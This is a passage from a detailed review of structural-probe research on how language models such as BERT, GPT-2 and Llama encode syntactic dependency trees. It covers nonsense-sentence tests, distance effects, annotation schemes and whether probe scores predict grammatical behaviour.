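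This left 500 sentences, on which Hewitt and Manning's probe for BERT scored 52.4, compared with 76.4 on the originals. Two human raters also compared 80 pairs of sentences and agreed that both sentences had the same structure in 68 of them. On those 68 pairs, the probe's score fell from 78.2 to 56.6.

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) found much smaller losses. They replaced each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. They then used language-specific rules to correct details such as the choice between "a" and "an". They used the labelled probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, trained on normal sentences, and scored it by the share of words whose head it found. This is stricter than UUAS because the direction of the link has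 to be right.

| Nonsense test | Model | Probe | Normal | Nonsense | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords | BERT-large | Perceptron | 78.9 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| Real words, chosen to be unrelated | BERT | Structural | 76.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |
| The same, approved by raters | BERT | Structural | 78.2 | 56.6 | 21.6 |
| Real words from the same syntactic context | Multilingual BERT | Labelled | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
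| The same | RoBERTa-base | Labelled | 70.9 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| The same | GPT-2 | Labelled | 53.1 | 49.5 | 3.6 |
| The same | mGPT | Labelled | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |

The table covers English only, and the two pseudoword scores come from Chervenak. In the other four languages that Arps and colleagues tested, multilingual BERT lost between 3.2 and 7.3 points. mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right, lost between 5.4 and 12.6 points, with the largest loss in Arabic.

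Chervenak's result would mean that nearly all of the probe's advantage depends on meaning, because a score of 52.4 is hardly better than the 48.9 that the word-order chain gets on the full Penn Treebank test set. If Arps and colleagues are right, the probe keeps most of that advantage without relying on meaning.

Part of the difference comes from how the sentences were chosen. Chervenak looked for the least related words, while Arps and colleagues took any word that fitted the syntactic context. Damaged grammar can also lower a probe's score. Arps and colleagues' probes did worse when replacement words were matched only by part of speech and the language-specific rules. Matching by part of speech can give "sleep" an object, for example. But Chervenak's tags should prevent most such errors, and the loss was almost as large on the 68 sentences that both raters approved.

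The training text may matter too. Chervenak's probe was trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which the same phrases recur, so it may rely on familiar word pairs more than a probe trained on varied web text would. Testing the same probe on both kinds of nonsense would show how much each difference contributes.

The probe's errors in Chervenak's experiment partly fit a reliance on word meaning. Links between two content words, such as a verb and its subject, lost more accuracy than links between a content word and a function word, though the difference was just significant (p = 0.041). Links between determiners and nouns also lost accuracy, which is harder to explain by meaning. In one sentence, the probe correctly linked "a" to "share" in "$14 a share", but after the substitution it linked "a" to "$14".

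### Distance, depth and nouns in between

Word order cannot explain everything the probe finds. On the Penn Treebank, 48.9% of links join neighbouring words, and the best probe of 2019 recovered 82.5% of all links. Even if the probe found every link between neighbours, it must also have found about 66% of the remaining links, which a baseline that only joins neighbouring words would miss.

A linear probe can use word order, because the word vectors contain it. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a linear classifier on pairs of word vectors from RoBERTa's last layer. It correctly identified which word came first in about 81% of cases. A structural probe might therefore predict short distances between neighbouring words regardless of how they are related grammatically.

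Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the distance between words in their 2025 study, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained structural probes and Polar Probes, which also predict each link's type, on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral. They then tested the probes on 80,000 sentences generated from templates with a small vocabulary, and measured how often the predicted tree linked a subject to its verb.

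In the simplest sentences, adverbs separate the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The tree distance between "mouse" and "moves" is always 1, but accuracy fell by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two words were three positions apart.

Deeper nesting also made links harder to find. In centre-embedded sentences, which put one clause inside another, the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other, yet accuracy on this pair fell as the nesting grew deeper. Distances between the models' raw vectors did as well as both probes in this test, probably because the two words were adjacent.

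A centre-embedded sentence with two nested clauses is "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves":

| Subject and verb | Word-order distance | Tree depth of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 9 | 0 |
| cat, chases | 5 | 2 |
| fox, protects | 1 | 4 |

The probes did best on the innermost pair. If depth were the main difficulty, they should have done best on the outermost pair, "mouse" and "moves", so word-order distance has a stronger effect than depth. In sentences where each subject stands next to its verb, such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", the probes recovered the first and last pairs better than those in the middle.

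The most surprising failure was on short sentences with one prepositional phrase, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", where the Polar Probe produced more wrong parses than right ones. Here "cat" is an attractor, a noun that can be mistaken for the subject, and it stands right before the verb. The probes often linked "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree has no loops, so a parse with both links can't also have the correct link between "mouse" and "cat".

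The Polar Probe made significantly more errors when the attractor noun agreed with the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", either noun could be the subject of "moves", but in "The mouse by the cats moves" only "mouse" could be. The probe's distances therefore reflect grammatical number as well as position. It also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare the probe's errors to people's, since people also make more agreement errors when another noun intervenes, but they call the resemblance superficial because people have no trouble with a single prepositional phrase.

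The 2019 blog post used BERT-large for its four sentences, where extra nouns did not separate subject and verb. BERT-large also handled the prepositional phrases in the 2025 tests somewhat better than the two left-to-right models did, so the post's examples may have shown the method at its best.

On the treebank's natural sentences, both probes recovered links far better than either the distances between raw vectors or a baseline that predicts word-order distance plus a little noise. But for links whose head was ten steps below the root, the probes did no better than the raw vectors.

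Vigneaux and colleagues found the same decline with word-order distance in BERT-base and four other models on the Penn Treebank. Accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. Grammatical relations with twice the typical distance between their two words had about 17 fewer links recovered out of every 100, after controlling for the spread of distances and the variety of heads.

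The decline in accuracy with distance differs a lot between relations. Negations and auxiliaries follow it almost perfectly. Clausal complements, like the link between "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", hardly show it, even though they span some of the longest distances. A probe that simply tended to link nearby words should lose accuracy on every relation as the distance grows.

Vigneaux and colleagues checked their method on a version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences, and the decline in accuracy on longer links disappeared. But the probe's best UUAS on that model was 9.3, about what random trees would score on 20-word sentences, so its accuracy could not fall much on longer links.

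Ravishankar and colleagues got a more useful result from the same shuffled model by using a bilinear probe for heads. The probe's scores on the shuffled and normal models were closest for links between neighbouring words, and the gap grew for longer links. They attribute this to the shuffling used in training, which moved whole words and so kept the pieces of a long word next to each other. The model could therefore still learn to attend to adjacent positions.

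### Causes of the distance effect

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may favour neighbouring words because links between adjacent words are by far the most common in their training data. The same argument applies to the structural probe, although its loss covers all pairs of words, not only linked ones. Tree distance tends to grow with word-order distance, so a map that keeps neighbours close together lowers the loss overall, even though some neighbours aren't close in the tree.

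Their results support this explanation. As they added adverbs between subject and verb, the Polar Probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe, although both used the same vectors. At least part of the effect must therefore come from how the probe is trained. They recommend training probes on controlled sentences with long and deep links. Such a probe would also have to do well on ordinary sentences, because it could succeed on the controlled ones by learning their templates.

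Another possible cause is that models encode syntax on a curved surface, which a linear map distorts. The hyperbolic probe's larger gains on long sentences and distant words fit this explanation, though differences in training may account for some of these gains. Curvature explains the errors on "The mouse by the cat moves" less naturally, because the sentence is short and its tree is shallow.

The errors could also arise because the models don't encode the right structure. BERT-large makes milder errors, which suggests that this plays some part. In a left-to-right model, only the verb's vector can show which noun is its subject, whereas BERT can adjust the nouns' vectors too. But reading direction can't be the main cause of the distance effect, because Vigneaux and colleagues found the effect in both kinds of model.

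Errors that look like a failure to encode syntax can also arise later in the model. In "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one who will leave, although Ben is nearer to "leave". Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested seven models on sentences like this in English, Chinese and German, and compared each model's answers with what a probe could recover from the model's vectors. Overall, the probes were at least as accurate as the models' answers, and their advantage was concentrated in sentences where choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer.

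So a model can choose the nearest noun in its output even when its vectors contain the right one. This makes it less likely that the models fail to represent such links. But Lu and colleagues' probes only chose between two options and did not have to recover a tree, so a model could encode who leaves without placing the words at the right distances.

### Surprisal and the loss of meaning

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the probes do worse on words with high surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word based on the words before it. On the treebank, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the two linked words were surprising. A classifier that predicted the probe's successes relied mainly on word-order distance and depth, and much less on surprisal. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the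 verb and fell slightly with that of the subject.

They inferred that probes should perform better on nonsense than on long or deep links. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky results, because the probes clearly did worse on pseudowords, which are about as surprising as words can be.

The two findings are compatible because a word can be surprising and still make sense. In "The dog chased Kevin", the name is hard to predict but makes sense as something a dog might chase. Most surprising words in ordinary text are like this. "The freezer is being adjourned" also contains surprising words, but their meanings don't fit together, and only that mismatch would mislead a probe that relies on related meanings. Pseudowords add a further difficulty because the model doesn't know their parts of speech.

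Other evidence also suggests that improbable words do not explain the probes' lower scores on nonsense sentences. Arps and colleagues confirmed that the language models gave the vast majority of their nonsense sentences a lower probability than the originals. In English, the nonsense lowered RoBERTa's probabilities by more than GPT-2's, but the probe's score fell by 3.6 points on both. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of model need different formulas for a sentence's probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that the scores of a linear probe for grammaticality correlate only weakly with sentence probability. The probe was better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while probability was better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

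The sizes of these effects only partly fit the inference. Accuracy fell by about 40 points with three positions between subject and verb, while pseudowords lowered BERT's accuracy by 12 points and the nonsense text of Arps and colleagues lowered it by 4. But Chervenak's nonsense text lowered accuracy by 24 points across all links, including easy ones such as those between determiners and nouns, so its effect on subject-verb links alone may be closer to 40.

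Separating surprisal from meaning requires nonsense that is easy to predict. If a left-to-right model reads a nonsense sentence such as "The freezer is being adjourned" twice, it can predict the second copy almost word for word. An experiment could run the probe on both copies of normal and nonsense sentences that have the same trees. If nonsense lowers the probe's score as much in the second copy as in the first, the drop comes from meaning, but if the drop mostly disappears, low probability was the cause. The normal sentences are needed because repetition may change the vectors in other ways.

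Training a structural probe on nonsense sentences, then testing it on both nonsense and normal text, would show whether the loss lies in the probe or in the model. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell lacked the training data for this, but the treebanks of Arps and colleagues provide it. If the probe did as well on nonsense as an ordinary probe does on normal text, the vectors would contain the tree without the help of meaning, and the earlier losses would be due to B. If it did no better on nonsense than the earlier probes, that would mean the model builds a worse tree when the words don't fit together.

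That second outcome is possible because models sometimes use meaning in place of structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares answers about centre-embedded sentences that have the same structure but either plausible content (doctors who prescribe drugs) or implausible content (doctors who deliver mail). The models did worse on complex questions when the content was plausible, because familiar patterns led them away from the answer the structure required.

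## Which tree is encoded, and where in the model

A structural probe learns from trees that people drew following an annotation scheme, and other schemes give different trees for the same sentence. Even if a probe ignored word meaning and word order, we still wouldn't know whether the model's vectors encode the treebank's tree or a similar one.

### Two ways to attach a preposition

Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other. In "The dog ran from the room", the noun "room" attaches to "ran", and "from" attaches to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of the scheme, makes the preposition the head of its phrase:

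```
UD                  SUD
ran                 ran
├── dog             ├── dog
│   └── The         │   └── The
└── room            └── from
    ├── from            └── room
    └── the                 └── the
```

UD is designed to make trees look alike across languages. Finnish can express "from" with an ending on the noun, so UD links the verb directly to the noun, which gives English and Finnish the same structure. SUD keeps such differences visible. The schemes also treat auxiliaries differently. In "has chased", the root is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD.

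The two trees above share four of their five links. If a model's vectors encoded the SUD tree exactly, the tree recovered from them would have a UUAS of 80 against the UD tree. Nine of the 15 distances between words differ across the two trees, each by one link.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained probes on both schemes in 13 languages. They probed multilingual BERT and 13 ELMo models, one per language, and counted how many words the probes assigned the right head.

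On average, scores were higher for UD than for SUD. On BERT the lead reached 3 points at layer 7, and 4 points when the probe used a learned weighted average of all the layers. In Italian and Japanese it exceeded 10 points. Basque, Turkish and, less clearly, Finnish tended to score higher for SUD, mostly in the lowest and highest layers. The results for Turkish are inconsistent, because the paper also reports scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.

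UD's lead over SUD hardly changed when Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, so treebank size does not explain it. SUD is also not harder to parse in general. A full parser whose training also adjusted BERT's weights found 89.9% of heads with UD and 89.6% with SUD.

Tree height explains much of UD's lead over SUD. Each preposition or auxiliary adds a level to a SUD tree, so the longest path down from the root averages 5.9 links in SUD and 4.2 in UD. In Japanese, where a quarter of all words are postpositions (prepositions that follow their noun), the height nearly doubles, from 4.4 in UD to 8.2 in SUD. In Turkish it rises only from 3.0 to 3.4. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's lead (0.82).

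So BERT may arrange words more as UD does, or structural probes may do better on shallow trees. The second explanation is plausible because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes do badly on deeply nested links. Training both kinds of probe on an untrained network would help decide between these explanations, but the study has no such baseline. The probes' bias towards neighbouring words can't explain UD's lead, since SUD links are slightly shorter on average (3.00 positions against 3.14).

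### Two trees from the same vectors

The gap is also small, so the same vectors yield either tree almost equally well. A single linear map can turn one scheme into the other. Suppose the vectors contain an exact UD tree in which each type of link has its own fixed direction. Let *p* be the step from a verb to a noun with a preposition, *q* the step from the noun to its preposition, and *r* the step from the noun to "the". Take a map that sends *p* to *a* + *b*, *q* to −*b* and *r* to *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular and have length 1.

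| Word | Position in the UD tree | Position after the map |
|---|---|---|
| ran | 0 | 0 |
| room | *p* | *a* + *b* |
| from | *p* + *q* | *a* |
| the | *p* + *r* | *a* + *b* + *c* |

The map puts "from" one unit away from "ran" and makes the squared distance between "ran" and "room" 2, as in SUD. The same map works for every sentence of this kind, so a probe could learn it. It would not work if each link had a new random direction, because the step to the noun would then give no information about the step to the preposition.

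A probe's success with one scheme therefore does not show that the model uses that scheme. The Penn Treebank trees that Vigneaux and colleagues used mix two schemes, with prepositions heading their nouns, as in SUD, and auxiliaries depending on the main verb, as in UD.

### Same dependency tree, different structure

Another approach is to keep the dependency tree fixed and check whether the probe's distances still change. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared sentences like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him", which have identical dependency trees. Generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, gives them different structures that include unpronounced elements. With "seemed", "they" starts as the subject of "annoy" and moves up into the main clause, which linguists call raising. With "wanted", "they" is the subject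 of the main verb from the start, and the lower clause is larger and has its own silent subject, which linguists call control.

If the vectors reflect this difference, "they" should be farther from the words of the lower clause when the main verb is "wanted". Kennedy trained probes on the Penn Treebank for eight models, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. She applied them to 33,120 generated sentences, with six main verbs of each kind, and dropped the 12% of measurements for which the probe's tree had the relevant links wrong.

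| Pair | Tree distance | Probe distance, control ("wanted") | Probe distance, raising ("seemed") | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | < 0.001 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | < 0.001 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The first three pairs differ in the predicted direction. The last pair lies entirely inside the lower clause, where the theory predicts no difference. But for "they" and "to", only RoBERTa-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B individually showed a significant difference. This fits poorly with the generative explanation, since a larger clause should put "to" farther away as well. Kennedy suggests that models may encode structure differently for words with almost no meaning.

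Word meaning could also produce these results. People who want to annoy someone do both the wanting and the annoying, whereas "seemed" gives "they" no role of its own. Kennedy accepts this reading and argues that syntax and meaning are too entangled to separate completely. Each group has only six verbs, so the results could also come from some other property that "wanted", "hated" and "promised" share. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, which read from left to right, the vector for "they" is the same in both sentences, so the difference must come entirely from the words after the main verb.

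### Questions with three kinds of clause

In May 2026, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* extended the approach to 13 newer models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. Chen and Chin trained a probe of rank 64 for every layer on the English Web Treebank. They then measured distances in 1,000 sets of three questions:

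| Clause | Example | Tree distance, what–him | Tree distance, him–eat | Phase boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last column comes from Chomsky's phase theory, in which grammar builds a sentence in chunks, called phases, and closes each one before going on. "What" starts as the object of "eat" and crosses phase boundaries as it moves to the front. Chen and Chin predicted that more boundaries would put "what" and the lower subject farther apart. For the lower subject and its verb, they also assumed that words inside one completed phase end up closer together. "He" and "ate" share a phase that the other two clauses lack, so the finite distance should be shorter than the bare one. "Him" and "to eat" share no such phase and have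 a boundary between them, so the infinitival distance should be longer.

Both predictions for subject and verb held in all 13 models, at most layers of each. The median change in subject–verb distance from the bare clause was between −0.10 and −0.29 for finite clauses and between +0.08 and +0.31 for infinitival ones. These effects are modest, since the distances are typically 2 to 3. "What" and the lower subject were 0.10 to 0.50 farther apart in finite clauses in every model. The infinitival effect on this pair was weaker and clearly positive in only ten models.

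Word-order distance could explain the infinitival effect on subject and verb, because "to" stands between them, but not why "he" is closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat", since the words are adjacent in both pairs.

The verb of the main clause differs between the conditions, so Chen and Chin ran a control that always used "expect", comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival distance was longer than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. They conclude that the verb's meaning cannot explain the results. That is too strong for the most striking result, the difference between finite and bare clauses, because with "expect" the finite distance was shorter than the bare one in nine models and longer in four. Only the difference between finite and infinitival clauses holds in every model, and the extra word "to" could produce that by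 itself.

In their causal test, they used activation patching. They ran a model on a question with "expect", and in an early layer replaced the vector for "expect" with the vector for "think" from the matching finite question. The input words stay the same, so any change in the distances must come from the swapped vector. The swap should move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" together, and the reverse swap should do the opposite.

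All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models, and most were between 0.2 and 0.6. In three more models, one of the two swaps worked as predicted. If the signs were random, all four would be correct in fewer than one of the 13 models on average, or in about three if the reverse swap always produced the opposite changes. Swaps between verbs that take the same type of clause had smaller effects, at most 0.17, with no consistent sign. Chen and Chin counted the largest significant change among up to three neighbouring layers, and the predicted sign did not hold at every layer. They have no explanation for the models that behaved differently.

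The swap replaces a verb of wanting or expecting with a verb of thinking or saying, so it changes the meaning as well as the clause type. The control with "expect" keeps the meaning constant but changes the wording. Each experiment addresses the explanation that the other leaves open, but neither rules out both meaning and wording.

Frequency is another possible explanation. A subject directly followed by its tensed verb, as in "he ate", is far more common in English than "him eat". Chen and Chin found the finite effect for at least 18 of their 20 lower verbs in every model, so a few common phrases can't be responsible. But the pattern of a subject followed by a tensed verb is common for all 20 verbs, both in the text that trained the models and in the treebank that trained the probes.

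The treebank could matter more directly. Chen and Chin checked their tree distances with an automatic parser, which almost always attached "him" to "eat". They mention a rival analysis that attaches "him" to the higher verb. If the treebank's annotators used that analysis for both "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", the probes learned a distance of 2 between "him" and "eat" but 1 between "he" and "ate". The shorter finite distance would then come from the treebank's annotation, not from extra structure in the model. This can't explain the results for "what", because it predicts that "what" is closer to "he" than to "him", and Chen and Chin found the opposite. Looking up how the treebank annotates such sentences would settle whether it explains the subject-verb result.

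### Small phrases first

In *Derivational Probing* (2025), Someya, Yoshida and colleagues asked in which layers different parts of a tree appear. They separated the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside phrases such as the subject and object. A model could build either set of links first, or both together.

They trained a probe for every layer of BERT on a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it. To locate each part of the tree in the model, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much adding that layer raised the UUAS for that part. If the score rose from 40 to 60 at layer 1, to 75 at layer 2 and to 80 at layer 3, the average would be (20 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 40, or about 1.6.

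In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the links that form a sentence's main frame appeared in later layers than the links inside phrases. This held across four common sentence types in a set of 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with trees from an automatic parser. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth, so not all transformers share this order.

The order in BERT may depend more on word-order distance than on position in the tree. Links inside a phrase usually join words close together, while links to the main verb often span several words. Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers recover more of the long links, which fits both explanations. The annotation scheme also affects which links belong to the main frame. In "The match ended in a goalless draw", the parser makes "in" a dependent of "ended", whereas UD would link "ended" to "draw", three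 words after "in". Comparing long links inside phrases with short links to the main verb would separate the two explanations.

Someya and colleagues also compared the order with BERT's choice of verb form in sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the model preferred the wrong form, the main frame formed earlier in BERT-base, and later in BERT-large, than when it preferred the right one. They infer that there is a best time to build the main frame. The evidence is thin, because the two models showed opposite patterns and made few errors in 1,000 sentences, 16 for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large.

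On newer models, the best layer for recovering the whole tree varies more than the early results suggested. Kennedy found it at layer 5 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, Vigneaux and colleagues found the peak after layer 8 of 28. In the 13 models Chen and Chin tested, scores rose to a plateau in the middle of the network and then declined moderately.

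Probes do not recover trees more accurately from newer models. Each model Chen and Chin tested had a best UUAS between 56 and 67 and a best distance Spearman between 0.65 and 0.76. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 82.5 for BERT-large in 2019, which came from a different treebank and a model that reads in both directions. Chen and Chin tested only base models, not instruction-tuned ones.

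### Sounds, word meanings and training

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the structural probe's loss for structures besides syntax. For vowels, the target was the number of articulatory features in which two vowels differ, such as tongue height. For nouns, it was the number of links between them in WordNet's hierarchy of meanings. They probed text models (Pythia and Llama 2) and Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech without any text. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted distances at the best layer.

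| Structure | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Noun meanings | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Syntax | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

As text models grow, their syntax score levels off early, while their score for noun meanings keeps rising until about 7 billion parameters. Larger models therefore seem to represent syntactic trees only slightly better than smaller ones.

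The speech result needs a control for word order. Speech models trained only on music, environmental sounds or French also scored fairly high on English syntax, but their distances matched the word-order chain about as well as the tree. Only the models trained on English speech matched the tree better than the chain.

Orhan and colleagues also probed saved copies of the speech model from different points in its training. Vowel structure appeared first, then some structure in noun meanings, then syntax, with each step taking roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Vowel structure took about a billion words to appear, counting repetitions, while a child hears about 10 million words in the first year. They leave open whether meaning comes before syntax, because the speech model's score for meaning was very low and came mostly from similarities in sound. They show this sequence only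 for the speech model.

In Llama 2, the directions that the syntax probe uses hardly overlap with those for noun meanings. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the overlap was at most 0.042. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.039, so the model does not seem to align the two sets of directions or separate them more than chance would. BERT also showed no overlap between the axes for syntax and for WordNet.

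In layer 15 of Llama 2, the syntax subspace accounted for more than 60% of the variation in 36 individual units, much more than labels for part of speech and type of link could explain. This suggests that the tree geometry encodes more than the grammatical categories of single words. But the calculation is partly circular, because these units also have some of the largest weights in the probe that defines the subspace.

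### One tree or graded closeness

Strictly, "the model encodes the syntax tree" means that the distances between its word vectors match those in the treebank's tree. The results on UD and SUD support this weakly, because scores on the two schemes differ by only a few points and the height of the trees may explain the gap. More loosely, it means that the distances match those in some tree close to the treebank's. Transfer between languages fits this looser meaning well, because a probe that transfers has found something that is not specific to one treebank.

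In the loosest sense of encoding a tree, the distance between two words would vary by degree with their relation, the type of clause and perhaps the verb, and several trees could be read from the same distances. Getting a tree from the probe doesn't rule this out, because even randomly placed points have a minimum spanning tree.

The four-point test that Yang and colleagues applied to raw vectors checks for a tree without relying on an annotation scheme. It also works when links differ in length, because the two largest of the three sums are still equal. The true sums for "The", "dog", "chased" and "cats" are 2, 4 and 4. The invented predictions from the earlier spanning tree example give 2.3, 3.7 and 4.2, which is close to a tree but not exact. Nobody seems to have applied the test to the squared distances in a probe space. Training the probe on trees would itself make those distances more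 tree-like, so the test would need the same measurement on an untrained network for comparison.

For now, graded closeness fits the evidence best. It allows the length of a link to depend on the grammatical relation, as Coenen and colleagues found in BERT, and it allows distances to change while the dependency tree stays the same. The changes that Kennedy and Chen and Chin measured are small, though, mostly between 5 and 20% of the distance. Closeness in these models still roughly follows a dependency tree, with smaller differences that no dependency scheme records.

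## Whether the model uses the geometry

A probe can recover a tree from a model's vectors even if the rest of the model doesn't use that tree. The experiments described so far mostly support the claim that a linear map can read out an approximate dependency tree. Another claim is that the tree predicts behaviour, so that models make better grammatical choices where the probe recovers better trees. The strongest claim is that the tree causes behaviour, so that changing a model's vectors to encode a different tree changes the words it predicts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines causal probing, which tests for causes by changing a hidden vector and checking whether the next word changes.

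Prediction and causation can come apart. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle by hand doesn't bring any.

### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested whether probe scores predict a model's grammatical choices. Their team included Manning, who co-invented the structural probe. They used 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one read from left to right, like GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, seven read in both directions, like RoBERTa, and four were versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

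They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is paired with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model solves a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which are generated from templates and cover 13 phenomena.

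Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank, with trees from an automatic parser that follows Universal Dependencies. The probes were the structural probe at rank 256, the orthogonal probe of Limisiewicz and Mareček, and a "head word" probe, which uses distances under a linear map to pick each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at the probed layer. For each model they kept the layer with the best score on the treebank, which was usually in the first half of the network.

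A better model may have better vectors in general, which would raise both its probe score and its BLiMP score. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe, unrelated to trees, to predict the distance between the static GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This probe measures the general quality of a model's vectors, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which measure selectivity.

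They then averaged each probe's score over the grammatical BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy from that average.

| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher solves 1.3 points more of the pairs. The adjusted R² is the share of the differences between models that the line explains, with a correction that can push it slightly below zero. The structural probe explains about 5% of the differences, and none of the syntactic probes has a statistically significant slope. The control probe does almost as well as the structural probe. At the head word probe's layers, the control's slope is significant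 on the whole benchmark (*p* = 0.031, adjusted R² 0.117).

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a line for each of the 13 phenomena and corrected for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, the match between a word like "herself" and its noun, had a significant slope, with an adjusted R² of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. For subject-verb agreement, which should depend on the tree more than most phenomena do, the slopes were slightly negative.

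Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the result for anaphor agreement is spurious. The control probe, which contains no syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", so a probe can match a grammatical test by chance. Most models also solve nearly all the anaphor pairs, which leaves little variation to predict. But the control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement (adjusted R² 0.005), and adding it to the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope. The result may therefore be real, but one phenomenon in 13 is weak evidence for a general link.

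### Single links and single sentences

A probe's average score over all links may hide an error on the link that matters. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb form depends on the link between "prints" and "aggravate", so a mistake on "every" doesn't affect it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the probe's tree contained the critical link in four hard test sets. Two sets test subject-verb agreement with another noun between the subject and the verb. The other two test sentences like "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", where "that" in place of "who" would be wrong because "disliked" would have no object.

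They had to discard some sentences because Universal Dependencies does not always link a subject to the word that agrees with it. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", "plays" attaches to "alarmed" but agrees with "have". This left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets.

In three of the four sets, the probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's on the pair in about 40 to 60% of cases for most models, which is roughly what chance would produce. For example, if a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model solved 65% of the pairs, unrelated outcomes would match in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of cases.

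For each model, Agarwal and colleagues also compared UUAS on the sentence pairs it solved with UUAS on those it failed. If the tree guided the model's choices, UUAS should be higher on the solved pairs. At least five of the 32 models showed a significant difference in this direction on only 8 of the 67 test sets.

### What the missing correlation rules out

The regression over models is a weak test because the models are so similar. Most have a UUAS between about 65 and 80 on BLiMP and an accuracy between about 78 and 86%. With 32 models, a slope of 0.133 and a *p*-value of 0.117 correspond to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. At a slope of 0.30, the full range of UUAS would account for 4.5 points of accuracy, more than half the spread between models. The data are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

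Errors in the probe also flatten the slope. At a UUAS of 70, the model may represent 70% of the links, or it may represent nearly all of them in a form that the probe partly misses. The probe's known preference for neighbouring words is an error of the second kind and affects the hard agreement sentences most.

Agarwal and colleagues go too far in writing that their negative finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the tree, because a cause need not correlate with its effect across cases. Every petrol car needs fuel to move, but the amount in the tank doesn't predict a car's speed. All 32 models might rely on a tree to choose verb forms but differ in their BLiMP scores because some have seen more text or know rare words better. The comparisons within a single model are harder to explain this way and are stronger evidence against the probe.

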